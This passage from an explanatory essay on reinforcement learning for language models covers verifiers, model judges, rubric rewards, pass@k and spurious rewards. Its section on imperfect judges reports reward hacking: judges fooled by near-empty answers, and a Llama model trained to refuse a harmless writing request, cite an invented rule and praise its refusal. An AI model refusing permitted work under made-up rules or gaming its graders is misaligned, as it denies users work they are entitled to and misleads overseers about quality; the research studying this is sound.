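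Some researchers who helped to build the current methods also doubt that scaling them up will be enough. Jerry Tworek led OpenAI's work on its first reasoning models and has since left the company. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he once expected larger-scale reinforcement learning to lead directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that people can, but it turned out less powerful than he had hoped. Sutskever similarly thinks that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what models can do. Neither man gave measurements to support his view.

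The best available evidence against this view is the improvement Anthropic reported in Claude's open-ended programming. *RSI Is the New AGI* compares this with routine tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Between September 2025 and May 2026, its success rate rose from less than 20% to 76% on open-ended problems and from 65% to 90% on routine tasks. These figures show no sign that progress on less structured work is levelling off.

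Which kind of work improved faster depends on the measure. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. The Claude Code figures illustrate the problem. In percentage points, open-ended problems improved more than twice as fast as routine tasks, gaining at least 56 points against 25. But failure rates fell by similar factors, from 35% to 10% on routine tasks (a factor of 3.5) and from just over 80% to 24% on open-ended problems (a factor of about 3.4).

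Neither reading refutes Ord, because much open-ended programming is still checkable and because a curve can rise steeply before it reaches a plateau. His claim is testable only if it specifies the level of that plateau. If the level is near the best human performance, legal strategies or research plans that kept improving well beyond it would count against him, provided that real-world results improved too. If scores on such work stayed flat over several generations of models while scores in mathematics kept rising, that would support him.

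### The claim that learning must continue after release

A model could generalise extremely well and still not know what a particular client wants. Sutton told Patel that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn the peculiarities of its own job and colleagues as it works. He calls this the "big world hypothesis".

Ord told 80,000 Hours that a newly trained superintelligent system would be like an exceptionally bright graduate, still applying for entry-level jobs because it lacked experience. He guessed that reaching senior competence could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for a business cycle to happen before they could learn from living through it.

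"If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," Tworek says of AI models in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. A user can paste in the error message or try another prompt, but the model has no good way to update what it knows from the failure. He also describes training as fragile, which makes it risky to keep updating a model while people are using it.

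Patel also estimates that laboratories spend 30–50% of their compute on running models for users. He considers this wasteful because the models learn almost nothing from that work, although it is where they are used in real organisations and make real mistakes. He doesn't think keeping everything in the context window can replace such learning, because the stored material would grow with every user. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them to generalise.

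Part of Tworek's complaint may already be out of date. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that coding agents had changed sharply in December and now had the "long-term coherence and tenacity" to get through large tasks. An agent that keeps trying different approaches within a session can recover from failure without any change to its weights, though it may make the same mistake in a later session unless it has kept notes.

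Lessons from use also reach a model's weights, but slowly. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) reports Tworek's view that laboratories release a better model every quarter, largely by adding compute and data aimed at the previous one's weaknesses. He calls this loop powerful but slow. It can fix a weakness that many users share, but it won't teach a model how one particular office works.

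Even if this argument is right, progress needn't stay close to checkable work for long. Patel expects models to get gradually better at continual learning, where they keep learning from their work after release, as they did at in-context learning after GPT-3. Sutskever wants to build a system like a very able 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn any job. Tworek thinks AGI needs continual learning and still expects AGI by about 2029.

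An employer could test whether changing the weights is necessary. It could give a model with fixed weights the same job as a new employee, let both keep notes, and compare how much each had improved after six months. If the model improved as much as the employee, in-context learning would be enough for that job.

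## The view that checks can be built for most kinds of work

Amodei and the sceptics disagree about what happens to work that developers leave out of training, while other researchers are trying to include more of that work. If a developer can make a usable reward for legal or medical work, a model can practise that work directly, and it matters less whether skill at mathematics carries over. On this view, Wei is right that AI will solve whatever is easy to verify, but people can keep making more tasks verifiable by building new checks.

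Such a check needn't be perfect. GRPO only compares attempts at the same task, so a model could learn from a judge that puts eight attempts at a legal memo in roughly the right order. The published methods differ mainly in what the developer has to supply, which may be an expert's answer, a trained judge or a list of criteria.

### Comparing answers with an expert's

Many questions have a known answer that a simple program can't recognise when it is worded differently. In the exam questions collected for *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. Across other subjects, the share was 45.4%.

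They replaced the rule with a generative verifier, a language model that reads the question, an expert's answer and the last step of an attempt, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward is the probability that the verifier gives to 1, so an attempt it gives a 70% chance of matching gets 0.7. Such middling rewards are rare, and Suzuki (2026) notes in *SNLP2026*, a talk on the paper, that only about 9.8% of the rewards on one set of mathematics problems lay between 0.1 and 0.9.

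Running a large verifier on every attempt takes a lot of compute, so Su and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model judge 160,000 attempts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce its judgements. They used this small verifier to train another 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 college exam questions, in subjects from medicine and law to civil engineering. Its accuracy rose from 15.0% to 31.2%, compared with 24.2% when the reward came from a rule that checked whether the response contained the expert's answer. When they increased the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 examples in a separate run, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

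The small model's 31.2% was 8.6 points above the 72-billion-parameter model's 22.6%, and Su and colleagues made this lead their headline result when they published the work at a conference in 2026. But the large model hadn't been trained on these exams. Even supervised fine-tuning on the bare answers raised the small model to 23.1%, slightly above the large model. The large model also graded the test, and its verdicts were the basis for the training reward, so if the small model had learned to exploit a weakness in that grading, the resulting answers would have been marked correct.

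The verifier agreed closely with human markers. Suzuki gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That agreement may not last once a model trains against the verifier. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges of this kind with ten nearly empty responses, such as the single word "Solution". On some benchmarks, judges accepted them up to 80% of the time, despite having the right answer for comparison. Adding truncated answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data brought the rate close to zero, so developers can fix this weakness once they know about it.

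The need for a reference answer is harder to avoid. Exam questions come with one, but Suzuki notes that real problems often don't. The method extends RLVR to many more subjects, but mostly to questions that somebody has already answered.

### Rewarding the reasoning directly

VeriFree, a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, keeps the reference answer but removes the verifier. The model writes its reasoning z about a question x. The algorithm then discards the model's own answer, puts the reference answer y* in its place and calculates how probable the model finds it. The objective for one question is

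$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x,z)\big]$$

This follows from the RLVR objective. After a given piece of reasoning, the expected reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. If y* earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, the sum equals the probability of y*. RLVR estimates this probability by sampling an answer and checking it. VeriFree calculates it, which makes the training signal less noisy.

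Suppose a model writes two pieces of reasoning about a question, and gives the reference answer a probability of 0.6 after the first and 0.1 after the second. Under RLVR, the answer sampled after the better reasoning has a 40% chance of being wrong and getting no reward. VeriFree uses the probabilities themselves as rewards, 0.6 and 0.1. It then subtracts the average of the other rewards from each one. With only two rewards, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

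The update also trains the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning, in proportion to the same probability. Zhou and colleagues argue that this weighting matters because, if the reasoning concludes that seven apples are left and the right answer is six, training the model at full strength to write "six" would teach it to ignore its own reasoning. Two earlier methods train at full strength, which may explain why VeriFree does better.

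They trained base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from the web and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. Without a verifier, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for the same model trained with one. The 4-billion model went from 47.2% to 63.5% (63.0% with a verifier), and the 1.7-billion model from 33.3% to 46.9% (47.0% with a verifier). Removing the verifier lowered scores on this test by at most 0.1 percentage points.

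The derivation assumes that each question has only one correct answer, with only one wording. If the reference is "8/5", a model that usually writes "1.6" gets too little credit. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens, which limits the problem. It would be severe with longer answers. If a model gave every token of the reference a probability of 0.9, the probability of a six-token answer would be 53%, but that of a 500-token memo would be about 10⁻²³. VeriFree can therefore train a model to reach a short conclusion about a legal case, but it has no practical way to reward a good memo that differs from the reference.

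### Training a model to judge

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes RLLM, or reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model, a method that can work without a reference answer. Developers first train a language model to judge responses on tasks where they know the right verdict, so this stage is itself RLVR. The judge then compares several responses from the model they want to improve, and its verdicts become the rewards.

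*OpenReward* (2025) describes J1, an earlier judge of this kind, which turned both checkable and uncheckable prompts into judging tasks with a known verdict. Aggarwal and colleagues trained models with their own judge. They report that RLLM beat both a conventional reward model and a rule-based verifier on mathematics and physics, and also did better on instruction-following tasks with no checkable answer. The judge worked best when trained on responses from the model it would later grade. Trained this way, it outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model used as a judge without further training.

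RLLM doesn't entirely avoid the dispute over transfer, because the judge's skill has to transfer from training cases with a known verdict to cases without one. Following everyday instructions is also a fairly easy test of this, since most people can tell whether a response did what they asked. A judge of research plans would need knowledge that most people lack.

The same paper shows how much a bad verifier can harm training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on graduate-level problems whose answers were equations, matrices and similar objects, this time with reference answers. The model's average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.31 before training to 31.80 with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, but only to 16.30 with a rule-based checker. It fell to 9.54 with a small verifier built specifically to compare answers. The small verifier had matched human verdicts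 in 82.74% of 168 test cases, compared with 95.24% for GPT-OSS-120B. These were all cases on which two other graders had disagreed, so ordinary error rates were presumably lower. When the team trained the model on problems with mostly numerical answers, the choice of verifier hardly mattered, and scores ranged from 28.67 to 30.45.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues the opposite, that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both positions could be right if the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. A correct attempt then earns 0.9 on average and an incorrect one 0.1, so training still favours correct attempts, but more slowly. But if the verifier always accepts one type of wrong answer, that type earns the full reward every time, and training makes it more common.

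### Rubrics

For an open-ended task, a developer can break "a good response" into smaller questions that a judge can answer more reliably. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that response y meets it and 0 otherwise. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a correct answer.

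One of their prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A simplified rubric might give a weight of 3 to stating a safe dose, 2 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the problem at first, and 1 to using the patient's body weight. A response that meets the first and third criteria scores (3 + 1)/(3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or about 0.67.

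Partial credit is useful in GRPO. Suppose four attempts score 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 0 on a rubric. A verifier that passed only perfect responses would fail all four, and the model would learn nothing from them. The rubric scores have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the advantages are about +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The model learns to write more responses like the first, even though none of the four was fully right.

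Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using reference answers as a guide. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the same judge marked each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up the weights by formula. This method's relative improvement over the baseline was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria from doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

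They also compared six kinds of training on 1,000 HealthBench prompts that they had kept out of training:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

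Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about eight points, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. The 32.0% score with a rubric alone is the most encouraging result for this view, because a developer could use that method where nobody has written a reference answer. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as rubrics written by doctors, which makes the approach much cheaper.

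However, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in the tests as well as in training, so the trained model may have become better at medicine or only at getting high scores from GPT-4o-mini. The model also improved on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. That gain is better evidence of real learning, but it was much smaller. Developers can also use checkable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites an experiment in which this combination worked better than either kind of reward alone.

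### When the attempts are too poor to rank

A rubric can also show progress that a pass mark misses, as in an August 2026 experiment in which 12 models each made three attempts at the same research reproduction. The task came from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei on debate as a way of supervising AI systems. A small network has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A correct reproduction requires training the network and programming the game, which the rubric divides into 14 requirements.

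The number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward, but almost no attempt reproduced the whole experiment correctly until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to program a genuine version of the game, in one attempt out of three. Its successor o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two players cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

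These results only partly support the author's claim that the task would have looked unverifiable in 2023 because the attempts were so poor. The 14 requirements showed progress among fairly early models, so a detailed enough check could have distinguished some of their attempts. But GRPO needs differences between attempts by the same model, and three attempts are too few to show whether each early model's attempts would have varied enough.

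The task was also based on a published paper. The author could list 14 requirements because the experiment had already been done and described. Nobody can yet write such a list for a research idea whose value is unknown, however good the attempts become. This single reproduction, which was mostly programming, shows that a task can be easier to check than it looks, but not how common this is. A more informative test would have experts write requirements for a task they now consider uncheckable, and see whether the scores predict what they think of the work a year later.

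### Training against an imperfect judge

The main objection to all these methods is that a model trained to please a judge will learn whatever pleases the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score for a response y as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

where r_true is the real quality of the response, B is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers, and ε is random noise. The noise averages out over many attempts, but the bias doesn't. Reward hacking occurs when training raises B while r_true stays level or falls. The judge's score can't reveal this, because it only contains the sum.

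Researchers can measure the effect by having a stronger or independent grader assess the same responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that this independent score rose to a peak and then fell, while the training judge's score kept improving. On ResearchQA, one of the two benchmarks, the independent score ended 22 points below its peak. On the other, HealthBench-Hard, the gap between the two scores grew from 29% to as much as 44%. A developer with an independent grader could stop training at the peak, but such a grader may not exist for work that nobody can grade reliably.

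Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied the effect of using better judges. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller models to reproduce its scores. They used these smaller judges to train other models, then had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. When the small judges gave a score without reasoning first, every trained model eventually hacked the reward. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B improved its agreement with the gold standard, but the models still learned to exploit the judge.

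Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring could still earn high marks through a trick. Such judges had seemed to solve the problem because the models they trained also scored well with GPT-OSS-120B. But when the team read the responses, they found that one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. For example, it declined to write 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed. It behaved this way consistently in more than 100 responses that the team inspected. They rewrote the instructions to GPT-OSS-120B several times to warn against the trick, but this did not work.

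The same trick worked on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares responses. The Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Models that Liu and colleagues trained from two other starting points scored lower there, so the training doesn't always produce this result. Still, the result shows that agreement between several AI judges is weak evidence that the work is good.

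GPT-OSS-120B was also the verifier that worked so well for Aggarwal and colleagues, but there it had a reference answer and only had to decide whether two expressions were equivalent. Here it had to judge quality without one, and a much smaller model's outputs misled it. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that language models are far safer to use as graders when they have a reference answer.

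Several teams are working on remedies. The method in *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that a model can't settle on a way of satisfying one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as the model changes, and that improvements measured by the training judge may disappear when a stronger judge is used. Developers may therefore have to keep revising their checks for as long as they train on them. That is more work than writing an answer key, but it may still be worth doing in a field like medicine.

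OpenAI is also rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that can grade work in many fields. The rumours don't show how well such a system works. A demonstration on ordinary answers wouldn't show this either, because Liu and colleagues' judges also agreed closely with the gold standard before other models were trained against them. In a convincing test, human experts would grade the work of a model after long training against the verifier.

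### Whether the feedback exists to be collected

Better judges would not resolve the objection Reed (2026) raises in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed argues against the idea that AI systems able to do AI research would soon become superhuman at everything else without leaving the data centre.

Reed thinks models become good at what they practise but have nothing to practise on for most work. The internet contains a vast amount of actual code, but it mostly has descriptions and advice about raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. He says Claude can write compellingly about the card game Dominion but isn't great at its strategy, because its training rewarded advice that looks good over strategies that win. He argues that learning more from each example won't help if the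 relevant examples don't exist.

Developers might simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could tell whether its simulation was any good. He points to SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. By his account, the projects' own maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that its automatic graders accept. More speculatively, he argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what a new product is worth to them by buying it or not, so even an extremely intelligent simulator couldn't contain the answer beforehand.

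This second point applies more to business and politics than to medicine or law, where experts can grade much of the work without waiting for a market. In the SWE-bench example, developers also had a better check available. They could have asked the maintainers, which would only have been slower and more expensive. Reed expects AI companies to get the missing feedback by putting their models to work in the economy and recording what happens. If he is right, checks will come for many more kinds of work, but no faster than customers get their own results, and probably one industry at a time.

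## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

Even with a perfect check, training can only reward attempts that the model makes. RLVR might therefore only make a base model's rare successes common. Pretraining would then limit what a model can achieve, and adding environments would bring out existing abilities without creating new ones. If RLVR can lead a model to solutions that its base model would never have written, pretraining limits the model much less.

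### Measuring what a model can reach

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since nobody knows p, researchers sample a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

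The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts, picked from the n, that contain only failures. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 67%. The simpler formula underestimates pass@k on average, whereas the estimator above is unbiased.

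The value of k can decide which of two models looks better. Consider a base model that solves every problem in a test with probability 0.02 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. Suppose that after training, the model solves 70% of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, and its pass@256 is 70%. The base model's score overtakes the trained model's at about k = 60. The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve 30% of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

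### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found similar crossing curves. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter version specialised in mathematics, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six tests ranged from school problems to the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the larger tests and up to 1,024 on the smallest.

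The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), in some cases by nearly 30 points on the AIME. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, one of the six tests, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models in those experiments had already been through some post-training.

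On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, so a teacher can apparently supply reasoning that the student lacked.

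In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 on training problems | pass@1 on new problems | pass@256 on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

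Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. Much of the later training must have gone into learning those 2,000 problems. Some of the fall in pass@256 may therefore be due to the training set being so small.

The results are also less uniform than the paper's summary, in which Yue and colleagues report that base models consistently score higher at large k. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), though there was little room to improve on that test.

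*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the main finding with different evidence. It examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after RLVR. The base model solved every one of them within 64 sampled attempts, and on average 23.5% of its attempts at each problem were correct (pass@1).

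### Ability or lucky guessing

A model that makes a thousand attempts may hit the right answer by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but one correct AIME answer in 1,024 attempts is still weak evidence that a model can solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues checked for this problem in several ways. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and found a similar pattern in the curves. They also read the correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school-level test, the base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

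Their standard for a sound derivation may have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct is to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four kinds of object. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method was sound, but a strict marker wouldn't have accepted the working.

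*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure than pass@k, counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by RLVR, and found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Pass@k therefore overstates how well the base model reasons. However, the reasoning was judged by an 8-billion-parameter model, which may have made mistakes.

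Programming is a better test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base models overtook the RL-trained models there too when both were given enough attempts, so guessing can't explain the whole result, though it probably exaggerates the base models' lead on the AIME.

Even when the successes are genuine, pass@256 measures what a model can do when a perfect checker picks out the right attempt. A lawyer can't use a model that drafts one good contract in 256 attempts, because finding it would take longer than writing one. For work without a reliable check, users would mostly want training to make rare successes common, but RLVR needs such a check to find those successes.

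### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

GRPO, as noted earlier, learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, worked out how often this happens. If each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

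$$q = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

In groups of eight attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time provides a training signal in about 99% of groups. This falls to 15% for a problem it solves 2% of the time and 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. A problem that the model never solves provides no signal.

Researchers can't easily tell these two cases apart. If a model fails 256 times in a row, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that p, its chance of success on each attempt, is below about 1.2%. Even if p were 1.2%, about 90% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success.

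This explains why RLVR helps models solve few new problems, but not why the trained models can no longer solve some problems that the base models could. The probabilities of a model's possible responses add up to one, so when training favours the approaches that work most often, it makes the others less likely. An unusual approach that is right for only a few problems can then become too rare to appear even in hundreds of attempts.

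Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning on language models with the programs that mastered Go, which often started from random play and discovered strategies that no person had taught them. A language model has far more possible sequences to choose from, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Pretraining makes the search feasible by steering the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps it close to solutions it already tends to write. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 made the trained model slightly better at large k, but the base model still overtook it. Making the trained model's choices more random didn't close the gap either.

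A model's first progress on problems it never solves has to come from training on easier ones, so whether RLVR can add abilities depends partly on how well gains on the easier problems carry over to the harder ones.

### Longer training and better-chosen problems

Many of the runs that Yue and colleagues tested were fairly short and covered a single subject. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known attempt to train for longer and on more subjects, and it claims that longer training expands a model's reasoning boundaries. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes such training in detail.

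The main obstacle is that a model's attempts become more alike as training goes on. Nearly identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so the advantages shrink to zero. To counter this, NVIDIA sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and loosened the cap on how much one update can reward such tokens. It also skipped problems that the model always or never solved. It kept a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, but periodically replaced that reference with the current model so that the penalty didn't hold training back.

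NVIDIA used this recipe to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. However, sharpening alone could explain these pass@1 gains. The starting model had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so its reasoning ability didn't come from pretraining alone.

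*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared ProRL's model with its base model at many values of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In one family of puzzles, the models had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched. On the standard version, ProRL's model solved every puzzle on the first attempt, while the base model solved 14% on the first attempt and all of them within 64. With 15 points in the network, the base model needed 512 attempts to reach 100%. So on both versions, ProRL's training made the model reliable at puzzles the base model could already solve some of the time.

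On networks of 20 points, ProRL's model solved 88.1% of problems with one attempt and 98.0% with two, while the base model solved none. This is the best sign of a new ability in these experiments. Two attempts can't rule out that the base model might succeed once in several hundred. But a user would call the ability new if a model that almost always failed now almost always succeeds. The easier versions of the task may have made this possible, because the base model solved some of them and so training had successes to build on.

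Cai and colleagues tried to get past the limit deliberately, by finding the problems at the edge of a model's ability and giving it a little help with them. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, and repeated three steps for three rounds:

1. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how soon the first success came. "Frontier" problems needed between 33 and 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems had no success at all.
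2. They fine-tuned the model on solutions that a stronger model had written for 20 to 43 of the Frontier and Beyond problems.
3. They ran GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to push the model but easy enough to produce some successes.

Averaged over the five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, which left 350 unsolved. The difference between the two methods was largest for Llama on MATH500, where ordinary RLVR cut pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% and the curriculum raised it to 88.0%.

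This shows that developers can move the limit, but not that reinforcement learning alone moved it. Training on the teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, and Cai and colleagues don't report results for that training without reinforcement learning. Their starting scores are also strangely low. The DeepSeek model had been distilled to reason about mathematics, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at k = 1 and only 16.7% at k = 256. Cai and colleagues don't state how long answers could be. If the tests cut off long answers, part of the gain may have come from learning to finish in time. The paper's tables also give different pass@1 scores after the curriculum (63.9% in one and 46.1% in another for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500), though their pass@256 scores match.

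Ordinary RLVR wasn't always harmful at large k in these experiments. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

### When the wrong reward works

If RLVR mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, a very poor reward might also raise its scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics with five different rewards and measured the gain on MATH500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer added 27.1, and rewarding answers known to be wrong added 24.1. Rewarding attempts at random, with a probability of one half, added 21.4, and rewarding any response that put its answer in the requested format added 13.8.

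Random and wrong rewards rarely helped other model families. Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models gained little from them, and some got worse, although rewards for correct answers still helped OLMo considerably.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code that it can't run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with useless rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, which gives an overall accuracy before training of 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%. Raising the share of code to 90% would bring that to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 points. Even using code in every answer would add only 11.5 points, so the switch to code explains at most about half of the 21.4 points gained from random rewards.

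Random rewards still push the model in a particular direction, which is puzzling. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to the cap on how much each update can change a token's probability. If the cap is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11% before it reaches 1, so the cap never limits its increases but does limit its decreases. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and the model drifts towards what it was already likely to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that random rewards with a cap mainly change how varied the model's output is, because they contain no information to learn from.

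Others suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to contamination, the leaking of test problems into the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. Shao and colleagues' AIME scores fit this account. On the 2024 competition, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. That is only one comparison, and the 2025 problems may also have been harder for the model.

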